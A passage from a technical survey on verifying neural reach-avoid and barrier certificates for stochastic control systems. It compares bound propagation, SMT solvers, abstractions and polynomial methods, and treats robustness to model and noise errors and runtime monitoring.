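The drawback is that the verifier needs upper and lower bounds on f over any box of states, actions and noise values. Interval rules can compute these bounds if f is a formula made of sums, products and functions such as the sine, but not if f is available only as a simulator that returns the next state.

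### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation recovers the cancellation between terms in the same variable. It bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the input instead of by two numbers. The output of a ReLU neuron whose input y ranges from l < 0 to u > 0 lies between the lines 0 and u(y − l)/(u − l). A neuron that is always on or always off in the cell is already linear, so it adds no error. CROWN, a widely used algorithm, substitutes these linear bounds backwards from the output to the input, so terms in the same variable combine before the program takes a maximum.

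In the running example, a single cell from 0.4 to 1.8 now suffices on each side. The sum x + π(x) becomes 0.5x, so the next state 0.5x + 0.1ω lies between 0.1 and 1, where V(x′) = x′. Using the line 0 for the steep neuron gives the lower bound V(x) ≥ x. Subtracting the two bounds gives

E[V(x′)] − V(x) ≤ 0.5x − x = −0.5x ≤ −0.2.

Two cells are therefore enough to prove the expected decrease condition with ε = 0.2, the largest possible value. The noise needs only one cell because the bound is linear in ω and the noise averages to zero.

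Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, use a neural certificate V to bound the probability of becoming unsafe within a fixed number of steps. They bound V at the next state x′ from above and V(x) from below by linear functions of x, subtract the lower bound from the upper, and then maximise the difference over each cell of the state space. For additive noise, they need only the probability of each noise cell and that cell's contribution to the mean of the noise.

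The same idea extends to logRASMs. Suppose V(x′) is at most aᵢ·x + cᵢ when the noise falls in cell i, which has probability pᵢ. The function log Σᵢ pᵢ·exp(aᵢ·x + cᵢ) minus a linear lower bound on V(x) is convex in x, so its maximum over a box of states is at a corner. Checking the 2^d corners is therefore enough to prove the condition for the whole box.

The running example is a favourable case for linear bounds. Any line αy with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for a ReLU neuron, and with α = 1 the lower bound on V at x = 0.4 would be −5.75, so the cell would fail and the verifier would have to split it. In a trained network, many neurons switch on or off within a large cell, and each of them loosens the bounds. Linear bounds also take longer to compute for each cell. IBP takes about as long as two ordinary evaluations of the network, so its running time is proportional to the square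 of the layer width. CROWN substitutes backwards from every neuron, which takes time proportional to the cube of the width.

(With Gaussian noise, Mathiesen and colleagues stop a run when it leaves the state space and set the certificate to 0 there. This treats leaving as safe, but their definition of safety treats it as failure. The bound can therefore be too high if the noise can carry the state past the unsafe region. Setting the certificate to 1 outside, its level in the unsafe set, would fix this.)

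In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) measured how much linear bounds improve on interval bounds. They used neural networks as the system dynamics and degree-4 polynomials as certificates. The table gives some of the safety probabilities they proved. The published figures are consistent with a horizon of one time step, so they are useful for comparing the bounds but provide little information about safety over long runs.

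| System | Network for the dynamics | Regions | Interval bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2D) | 1 layer of 64 | 120 | 0.468 | 0.995 |
| Pendulum (2D) | 1 layer of 64 | 480 | 0.854 | 0.995 |
| Pendulum (2D) | 5 layers of 64 | 1,920 | 0.448 | 0.492 |
| Cart-pole (4D) | 1 layer of 128 | 3,840 | 0.193 | 0.599 |
| Wheeled robot (5D) | 1 layer of 512 | 1,728 | 0 | 0 |

For the shallow pendulum network, linear bounds on 120 regions gave better results than interval bounds on 480 regions. Most of this advantage disappears with five layers because their errors accumulate. On the systems with four or more dimensions, linear bounds added less than a fifth to the running time, since the search for the polynomial took most of that time.

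### Linear bounds for control barrier functions

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest speed-up over an older method, for deterministic systems in continuous time. A control barrier function B is nonnegative only at safe states. At each state where B is nonnegative, some allowed action must keep B from decreasing faster than a limit that shrinks to zero as B does. A system that starts at such a state can then stay safe forever.

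The rate at which B changes is its gradient times the velocity of the state, so the verifier has to bound the gradient as well as B. The gradient of a network is a product of matrices, one per layer. Vertovec and colleagues bound each matrix by linear functions and bound the products with McCormick relaxations, which are linear bounds on the product of two quantities with known ranges. They bound the dynamics with a first-order Taylor expansion plus a guaranteed bound on its error.

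The method uses simplices (triangles in two dimensions) instead of boxes and splits a simplex along its longest edge if the result is inconclusive. The opposite bounds can prove a candidate invalid, so the method also supplies counterexamples.

The method was compared with dReal, a solver described below, on benchmarks with two to four dimensions, using identically trained networks with tanh activations. Every certificate passed verification on a graphics card with only 6 GB of memory.

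| Layer widths | Regions examined | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 seconds | 635 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 seconds | 1,820 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 seconds | Timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 seconds | Timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 seconds | No result given |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 seconds | No result given |

Linear bounds were more than 300 times faster than the other method where both finished. The number of regions depends far more on the system than on the network. For example, two networks of the same size needed 1,432 and three million regions for different systems. A RASM verifier would not need gradient bounds, but it would have to average over the noise. Vertovec and colleagues leave reach-avoid certificates to future work.

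### Continuous time with random noise

A certificate for a discrete-time approximation proves nothing about the continuous system, since the two can behave differently. The usual continuous model is the stochastic differential equation

dx = f(x, π(x)) dt + g(x) dW,

where W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose displacement over a short time dt has variance dt. There is no next state at which to evaluate V. The decrease condition instead requires the expected rate of change of V, called the generator, to be negative outside the target:

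G[V] = Σᵢ fᵢ·∂V/∂xᵢ + ½·Σᵢⱼ (ggᵀ)ᵢⱼ·∂²V/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

The second derivatives appear because Brownian motion typically moves by about √dt in a time dt. The square of that movement is of order dt, so the curvature of V matters as much as its slope. For dx = −0.5x dt + 0.1 dW and V = x², the generator is −x² + 0.01, where the 0.01 comes from the noise. ReLU networks have kinks where the second derivative doesn't exist, so these methods use smooth activations such as tanh.

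This formulation avoids noise cells and also makes exits from the state space easy to handle. Because the path is continuous, a run must cross the edge of the state space to leave it, so an unsafe band around the edge accounts for every exit.

*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) was the first paper to verify neural certificates for such systems. The policy is fixed. The verifier uses IBP to bound V and G[V] on every cell, and splits a cell in half along each dimension if the upper bound on G[V] is not negative. It often has to split cells because products of derivatives make the bounds on G[V] much looser than those on V. The training loss still penalises a product of layer norms to keep the weights small, but the proof does not use this product.

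They tested two systems in two dimensions. On an inverted pendulum, a check took 15 seconds on average and training needed about three checks. On a geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise is proportional to the state, a check took 21 seconds and training needed about eleven. (Their formula for the generator omits the mixed derivatives, which is correct only if ggᵀ is diagonal, as it is in both examples. They also certify that the system stays in the target with a stated probability. On the pendulum this cannot hold for all time: the noise there never vanishes, contrary to an assumption of the theorem, so every run eventually leaves a bounded target. The reach-avoid guarantee does not depend on this.)

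*Training with Hard Constraints* includes the interval bounds in the loss and compares its results with those of Neustroev and colleagues' method, leaving out that method's staying requirement. The comparison uses a threshold of 0.95, and the reported times include training.

| System | Neustroev and colleagues | Bounds in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2D) | 49,306 cells, 129 seconds | 9,227 cells, 423 seconds |
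| Geometric Brownian motion (2D) | 92,911 cells, 54 seconds | 607 cells, 14 seconds |
| Geometric Brownian motion (3D) | Out of memory at 434,186 cells | 7,319 cells, 11 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion (4D) | Not run | 61,228 cells, 71 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion (5D) | Not run | 342,208 cells, 32 hours |

The cell counts are the safer comparison because they do not depend on the computer. Training against the bounds produces networks on which those bounds are tight, which saves far more cells than refinement alone. The exponential growth with dimension remains, however, and going from four dimensions to five multiplied the time by 27. Geometric Brownian motion is also an easy test because its drift is linear and its noise vanishes at the origin.

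Training a policy together with the certificate took longer on harder systems. It took 23 hours for a three-dimensional model of a tilt-rotor aircraft changing from hover to forward flight.

Neither paper uses a logarithm to reach higher thresholds. In continuous time, exp(V) falls in expectation exactly when G[V] + ½·‖gᵀ∇V‖² is negative, where ∇V is the gradient of V and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. A verifier that already bounds the gradient could therefore check a logarithmic certificate with little extra work.

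### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula about numbers and searches for values that make it true. To check a certificate, the user asks the solver for a state that violates one of the certificate's conditions. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. If it finds one, it returns that state as a counterexample. This method does not require a mesh or a Lipschitz bound.

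The solver works with the network's formula itself, so a loose bound does not cause a valid certificate to fail. But it may have to check very many combinations of active and inactive neurons. In 2022, Mathiesen and colleagues put the practical limit for such solvers and the related mixed-integer programs at 20 to 30 neurons in two or three hidden layers. The dReal results above reach somewhat larger networks, with two layers of 64 neurons, but only on some systems. For functions such as tanh, dReal works to a numerical tolerance, and *Training with Hard Constraints* points out that this can produce false counterexamples and waste training rounds.

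Noise adds another obstacle because the expected decrease condition contains an integral. The user has to replace this integral with a finite sum or a closed-form expression before an ordinary SMT solver can handle the condition.

### Finite abstractions

A finite abstraction needs no certificate network. The program divides the state space into regions and treats each region as one state of a Markov chain, a system that moves between finitely many states at random. The probability of moving from region A to region B depends on where in A the system is, so the program computes a lower and an upper bound on it. It then finds the smallest reach-avoid probability that any choice of transition probabilities within these bounds allows, which is a lower bound for the original system.

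In the running example, an abstraction could treat all states with 0.4 < |x| ≤ 1 as a single region. From x = 1, the next state lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the run stays in the region for that step with probability 1. The abstraction has to allow for this at every step, so its lower bound on the probability of reaching the target is 0.

Splitting the region at |x| = 0.6 lets the abstraction prove a reach-avoid probability of exactly 1, which no RASM can do when there are unsafe states. From the inner part, every next state is in the target. From the outer part, the probability of reaching the target in one step can be anything from 0 to 1, but a run that misses the target lands in the inner part and reaches it on the next step.

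The number of regions, like the number of cells, grows exponentially with dimension, and the program may have to store a probability interval for every pair of regions. It also has to compute these probabilities, which is easiest for simple additive noise. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-Regular Verification and Control*, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025) say they know of only one abstraction method that handles probability thresholds for general specifications of infinite behaviour, such as visiting a target infinitely often. That method requires additive control and additive noise with a symmetric, single-peaked distribution.

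A program can also choose the regions. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, group states by whether they satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The list starts with only the definition of the unsafe states. If the failure probability in the resulting abstraction exceeds the permitted limit, an SMT solver checks whether the real policy can produce the abstraction's unsafe runs. If it can't, the program adds inequalities that rule them out.

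The method always finishes eventually because the state variables are bounded integers and each random action has finitely many outcomes. It does not apply to continuous states. Within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, it completed 16 of 32 planning problems, with policies of two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. In ten of the 16, it proved that the policy fails with probability at least 0.95. In the other six, it confined the failure probability to an interval at most 0.04 wide. These results also give an upper bound on the success probability, which a RASM verifier does not provide. General-purpose model checkers solved only one of the 32 problems.

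### Polynomial and piecewise certificates

If the certificate and the dynamics are polynomials, a proof can cover all states without dividing the state space into cells. A sum of squares is never negative, so writing a polynomial as a sum of squares proves that it is nonnegative everywhere. Searching for such a form is a semidefinite program.

The running example has a polynomial RASM for ρ = 0.9, namely V = x⁴. It equals 1 at |x| = 1 and about 10.5 at |x| = 1.8. Its expected next value follows from the second and fourth moments of the noise:

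E[V(x′)] = 0.0625x⁴ + 0.005x² + 0.00002.

To prove a fall of ε = 0.023 outside the target, it is enough to write

V(x) − E[V(x′)] − 0.023 = (x² − 0.16)·(0.9375x² + 0.145) + 0.00018.

The first factor is nonnegative outside the target and the second is nonnegative everywhere, which completes the proof for every state at once. For ρ = 0.999999, the same construction requires x²⁴. High thresholds therefore require high degrees, and the semidefinite program grows quickly with degree and dimension.

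Mathiesen and colleagues compared their neural certificates with their own implementation of a sum-of-squares method. On a two-dimensional polynomial system, the best polynomial certificate proved a safety probability of 0.68, and the neural certificate proved 0.99. On a car model with non-polynomial dynamics, the sum-of-squares method gave no useful result, and the neural certificate proved 0.87. On a linear system, both methods proved a probability above 0.999, but the sum-of-squares method took minutes and the neural method took hours. The caveat about leaving the state space applies to the neural results for Gaussian noise.

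A neural policy is not a polynomial either. Mazouz and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions, bound the network's output in each region with linear functions, and require the certificate to satisfy the decrease condition for every output between those bounds. This makes the problem convex again, but the method again depends on a partition of the state space.

Henzinger and colleagues instead give up convexity. Their program treats the coefficients of the certificate, and optionally those of a polynomial controller, as unknowns. It turns the conditions into polynomial equations and inequalities and passes them to an SMT solver. On one-dimensional random walks, it took between 0.35 seconds and three minutes to prove probabilities of 0.9999. These systems are much smaller than the neural benchmarks, but their specifications include infinitely repeated visits, which a RASM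 cannot express.

Piecewise certificates use a separate constant or polynomial on each region. Linear programming can find the constants. In the running example, let V be 0 in the target, 0.5 up to |x| = 0.6, 1 up to |x| = 1, 1.5 up to the unsafe states and 1/(1−ρ) from there on. Each step lowers V by at least 0.5 until the system reaches the target, so V proves every threshold ρ below 1 and an expected time to the target of at most two steps. The definition of a RASM requires V to be continuous, which it is not, but the soundness proof never uses continuity. The jumps in V rule out a global Lipschitz check.

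### When a Lipschitz bound remains preferable

None of these studies tests its method against a RASM verifier that uses a global Lipschitz bound, and their systems, specifications and computers differ too much to rank the methods by running time. For each method, the table lists the requirements and the largest case mentioned so far in this report.

| Method | What it must know about the dynamics | Treatment of noise | Largest case |
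|---|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz bound | Values of f and Lipschitz bounds | Noise cells | 4 dimensions, in half of the runs |
| Linear bounds, neural certificate | Bounds on f over boxes | Noise cells | 3 dimensions |
| Generator bounds | Bounds on f and g over boxes | Exact average | 5 dimensions |
| SMT solver, neural certificate | A formula | Sum or formula needed | Two layers of 64 neurons, without noise |
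| Predicate abstraction | Finite list of outcomes per action | Exact probabilities | Policies with two layers of 64 neurons |
| Sum of squares | Polynomials, or linear bounds per region | Exact moments | 6 dimensions, over one step |

The Lipschitz method has the simplest code, which makes the program easier to check for mistakes. Once K is known, each cell needs only the value of the policy at its centre and a batch of interval evaluations of the certificate, which a graphics card can run for many cells at once. This is useful in two dimensions, where checking 100,000 cells this way can take less time than checking a few thousand cells that each need more computation.

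The method also works when f has no formula, as with a simulator that comes with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound. Vertovec and colleagues note that one can then derive linear bounds from a local Lipschitz constant. But such bounds combine the effects of the state and the action into a single error, so they cannot recover the cancellation between the two effects.

Even then, the verifier does not need a Lipschitz bound on the certificate V, because it always has V's formula. The Lipschitz bounds on f and π confine the next states from a cell to a box of radius (L_fx + L_fu·L_π)·τ around the centre's next state. Bounding V over this box with interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces the factor L_V with the slope of V where the next states land.

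## Errors in the model and in the noise distribution

A certificate proves that the model, meaning the dynamics f and the noise distribution that the verifier uses, meets the specification. A real machine's dynamics and noise differ from the model's. The proof still covers the machine if these differences are small enough, and the verifier's Lipschitz bounds show how small they must be.

### Errors in the next state

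Suppose that for every state and noise value, the machine's next state lies within a 1-norm distance e of the model's. The certificate's values at these two next states differ by at most L_V·e, and so do their averages over the noise. The initial and safety conditions do not involve the dynamics, so they still hold. If the verifier has proved an expected fall of at least m at every relevant state, the machine's expected fall is at least

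m − L_V·e,

which is positive if e is below m/L_V. The machine then satisfies the specification with the same threshold ρ, provided that it also stays inside the state space.

In the running example at ρ = 0.9, the grid of 122 cells leaves a margin m of about 0.0006, which allows an error of only 0.00005. Doubling the number of cells to 244 halves τ to 0.0057. The smallest margin becomes 0.2 − 17.375τ, or about 0.100, and the tolerance rises to 0.100/11.25, or about 0.0089. Even finer grids cannot raise the tolerance above 0.2/11.25, or about 0.018, because V falls by only 0.2 near the target.

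A verifier can also fix e in advance and subtract L_V·e as well as τK from the right-hand side of its test. For e = 0.005, the example needs 170 cells.

The example system can withstand much larger errors than the bound allows. V still falls in expectation for any e below 0.2, and every run still reaches the target with probability 1 for any e below 0.3. The bound is loose because, like K, it uses the global slope of V. A verifier that pushes a box of next states through V can instead enlarge the box by e. With small enough cells, it can prove a tolerance close to 0.2.

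### Errors in the noise distribution

The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Pair each modelled noise value with the true value to which its probability moves. From the same state, the two next states differ by at most L_fω times the distance between the paired values, where L_fω is a Lipschitz bound on f with respect to the noise. Averaging over all pairs shows that the certificate's expected next value shifts by at most

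L_V·L_fω·W.

This is one direction of the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. In the running example L_fω is 0.1, so the margin of 0.100 allows a distance W of up to about 0.089. That would cover noise uniform between −1.17 and 1.17 instead of −1 and 1. If both the model and the noise distribution are wrong, the proof requires L_V·(e + L_fω·W) < m.

The true distribution may change from step to step, because the supermartingale argument uses only the expected next value given everything so far. Gusts of wind may depend on earlier gusts, as long as the distribution of each gust given the past stays within Wasserstein distance W of the modeled distribution. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) describes uncertainty the same way, with an adversary who picks any distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of a nominal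 one at each step.

A different bound can be better for rare but extreme noise values. If the true noise differs from the model in only a fraction p of draws, and the verifier caps V at 1/(1−ρ), the expected value of V changes by at most p/(1−ρ). If leaving the state space counts as failure, the margin of 0.100 is then enough for p up to about 0.01, however extreme those draws are.

### High thresholds leave less room for error

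An earlier section showed that a RASM's margin m is at most 1 if some initial state lies outside the target, and that L_V is at least (1/(1−ρ) − 1)/dist(initial, unsafe). The tolerance m/L_V is therefore at most

dist(initial, unsafe)·(1−ρ)/ρ,

which shrinks roughly in proportion to the permitted failure probability. A logRASM avoids most of this loss for errors in the next state. If every next state moves by at most e, log E[exp V] rises by at most L_V·e, and L_V is much smaller. The table gives the limits for the running example on an infinitely fine grid.

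| Threshold ρ | Next-state error, RASM | Next-state error, logRASM | Wasserstein distance, RASM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.069 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.0016 | 0.034 | 0.016 |
| 0.999999 | 0.00000016 | 0.011 | 0.0000016 |

The logarithm does not help in the same way with the Wasserstein distance, which can be small even when rare noise values make the system fail. Suppose the true noise equals 13 once in 900,000 draws and otherwise follows the model. From x = 1, that value sends the system directly to the unsafe state 1.8, so the success probability is below 0.999999. The Wasserstein distance from the model is only about 0.000014. No certificate can prove the 0.999999 threshold for every noise distribution within that distance, because this one violates it. Claiming a success probability of 99.9999% therefore requires knowledge of events that happen about once in a million steps.

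Even the tolerance to next-state errors can be small for trained certificates. On the hard layout of the linear system, the logRASMs of Badings and co-authors had an average Lipschitz bound of 545 at ρ = 0.999999. With that bound, a margin of 0.1 would tolerate an error of only 0.00018, in a state space 3 units wide.

### Learning the dynamics from data

When engineers know f only from measurements, the verifier has no Lipschitz bound for it. The obvious estimate is the steepest slope among the samples, but this can never exceed the true constant. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret et al., 2025) makes this point about sampling the gradients of neural networks. In its tests on untrained networks, estimates from 50,000 samples tracked the exact constant closely, while LipSDP overestimated it substantially. A proof still needs an upper bound like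 LipSDP's, even though the sampled estimate is more accurate. If f is unusually steep on one part in 100,000 of the state space, 10,000 random samples miss that part with probability 0.9. K may then be too small, and a cell can pass even though the certificate fails inside it.

A sound method therefore needs an upper bound from another source, such as physics. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes a known, possibly loose, Lipschitz constant and calls this reasonable because many methods estimate such constants from data. But an estimate that may be lower than the true constant does not justify the assumption, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate.

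Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, replace the unknown dynamics with a neural network f̃ trained on data. Their certificates prove that a disturbance does not grow as it passes along a chain of vehicles, drones or power inverters. They measure the largest error ê of f̃ on a grid with step sizes Δ. No point is further than |Δ|/2 from the grid in the Euclidean norm, so the error anywhere is at most

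e = ê + ½·(L_f + L_f̃)·|Δ|.

The verifier then checks f̃ with an extra margin of L_V·e, as in the derivation above. L_V and L_f̃ are computed from the networks' weights, and L_f is assumed to be known from physics. Under that assumption, the guarantee needs no confidence level.

Zhou and colleagues study systems that are deterministic apart from a bounded disturbance, which is one of the grid's coordinates. Their method therefore requires measuring f at chosen values of the disturbance. On a machine with random noise, such as gusts of wind, the experimenter cannot choose the noise value, and each measurement mixes the error of f̃ with an unknown noise value.

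Mulagaleti and Del Prete also treat deterministic systems but can use random samples instead of a grid. If enough random samples in each of the q bands of their safe set pass a stricter test, their barrier function is valid with confidence at least (1−θ)^q, where θ is the permitted chance of error per band. For 32 bands and θ = 0.001, this bound is about 97%. The number of samples per band is proportional to log(2/θ)/r^d, where r is the radius the Lipschitz bounds can cover around each sample and d is the dimension.

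Random sampling does not reduce the work. For a square of side 2 with r = 0.01 and θ = 0.001, their formulas require about 226,000 random samples, while a grid guaranteed to leave no gaps needs about 20,000 points. In four dimensions, random sampling needs 5.8 billion points and the grid needs 1.6 billion. The confidence level also covers only the chance that the samples miss a violation, not the chance that L_f is too low, and in their example L_f is itself estimated from samples.

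Sampling whole trajectories avoids the exponential growth but gives a weaker guarantee. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, train a barrier certificate on runs of a deterministic system from N random initial states. With confidence 1−β, the certificate's conditions hold along a new random run with probability at least 1−ε. The value of ε depends on how many of the sampled runs determined the result. If ten out of 1,000 did, ε is at least 0.01. This guarantee covers typical initial states over a finite time, whereas a RASM covers every initial state with no time limit. The method still needs a Lipschitz constant for f to cover the moments between measurements. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists another approach for deterministic systems, which exploits the structure of the dynamics.

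If f is known and only the noise distribution is uncertain, data can give a rigorous bound on the error in that distribution. Suppose engineers can observe individual noise values, which are known to lie between −1 and 1. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, about 930 independent observations give an empirical distribution within W = 0.089 of the true one, with 95% confidence. The verifier can use the empirical distribution as its model and rely on the margin to cover the difference. The final claim, that the system succeeds with probability at least 0.9, then holds with 95% confidence. At ρ = 0.999999, where a RASM tolerates a distance of at most 0.0000016, the same method would need about three trillion observations. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) addresses unknown noise over a finite time.

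### Changes in a known region

The bounds above allow a small error everywhere, but sometimes the model is completely wrong in one place and correct elsewhere, for example after someone spills water in one room of a warehouse. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how to reuse a RASM in this case without knowing the new dynamics.

Let c be the minimum of V over the changed region. If c is at least 1, V still proves the specification with the threshold

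ρ′ = min(ρ, 1 − 1/c).

V is at least 1/(1−ρ′) throughout the changed region, so V does not have to decrease there to be a RASM for ρ′. At states outside the region, the expected decrease condition involves only one step from the current state, so the change does not affect it. In effect, the method counts entering the region as failure.

In the running example, suppose the dynamics change wherever |x| ≥ 1.5. V is at least 6.625 there, so the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.849. The true success probability is still 1, because no run from an initial state reaches that region.

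Lutz and colleagues also prove that V cannot certify a higher threshold for every possible change, since the system might simply stop in the changed region, where V would then not decrease. If c is below 1, they conclude that no threshold survives. (Both results need an exception for changed states inside the target, where a RASM does not have to decrease anyway. The minimum should cover only the changed states outside it.)

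For a neural certificate, interval bound propagation gives a lower bound on c, and the result stays sound if this bound replaces c. The computation involves neither the dynamics nor the noise, so it is about a thousand times faster than certifying again from scratch, which took 919 seconds on average. In one example, a robot moves between two rooms with a certified probability of 0.88. After an unknown change in a third room, this probability drops to 0.70.

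The result depends on how high the old certificate is in the changed region. Lutz and colleagues tested nine tasks with changes in seven rooms. Two tasks had certificates that were high in every room except the initial and target rooms. For these, reusing the old certificate gave an average threshold of 0.65, compared with 0.64 after training it further and 0.53 after training a new one. For the other tasks, further training gave better thresholds than reuse.

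Reuse also helps when a robot follows a chain of separately certified policies, because a planner can choose another route. In the warehouse, the spill reduced the original route's guarantee to zero, but a detour through other rooms still had a guarantee of about 0.34.

### Models with uncertain parameters

Engineers often know the form of the dynamics but not the value of a parameter, such as a mass or a friction coefficient. Treating this as a general error e ignores how the error depends on the state. In the running example, let the controlled system be x′ = ax + 0.1ω with an unknown constant a. The tolerance of 0.0089 allows a to differ from 0.5 by only about 0.005, because it must cover the error at |x| = 1.8, where the error is largest. But the same V is a RASM for every a between 0.3 and 0.7. The next state can be off by up to 0.36 at |x| = 1.8, where V has a large margin, and the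 error is small near the target, where the margin is small.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) treats each parameter as an extra state variable that never changes. An ordinary RASM for the enlarged system is a function V(x, a) of the state x and the parameters a, and it proves the specification for every parameter value in a given range. Because V(x, a) can vary with a, it may exist even if no single V(x) works for all parameter values. A Lipschitz-based verifier could check such a certificate, but each parameter would add a dimension to the grid.

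Mallik and Žikelić instead use polynomials and an SMT solver. Their program can also construct a controller, which may depend on the parameter if its value is available during operation. The program divides the parameter range into parts where it can prove the specification, parts where it can prove a bound for the opposite specification, and an undecided remainder. They tested it on three versions of a one-dimensional random walk. In two of them, the faster of two solvers decided 87.5% of the range in under three minutes. In the third, it decided 85% in 91 seconds but did not reach 87.5% within 15 minutes.

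### Detecting errors during operation

If the model error can't be bounded in advance, a monitor can test the certificate while the system runs. Noise can make V rise even when the certificate is valid, so a single rise isn't enough to reject it. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a running score that starts at 1 and grows whenever V changes by more than the certificate allows on average. As long as the certificate is valid, this score is a nonnegative supermartingale, so a monitor that raises the alarm when the score reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs.

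Small errors are hard to detect with monitors. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a linear controller's feedback by 5%, each of their three monitors raised an alarm in at most 19 of 50 runs, although the certificate was invalid throughout. When they weakened it by 20%, all three detected every violation, with median delays of about 1,350 to 2,260 observations. A machine that reaches its target within a few dozen steps would finish long before such an alarm, so its monitor would have to accumulate evidence over many runs. Giacobbe and colleagues also changed the dynamics for 16 neural controllers with logRASMs. The best monitor, which gives more weight to past observations from nearby states, raised an alarm in 43% of runs, compared with 11% for the other two. The certificate may still have held in some of the runs without an alarm.
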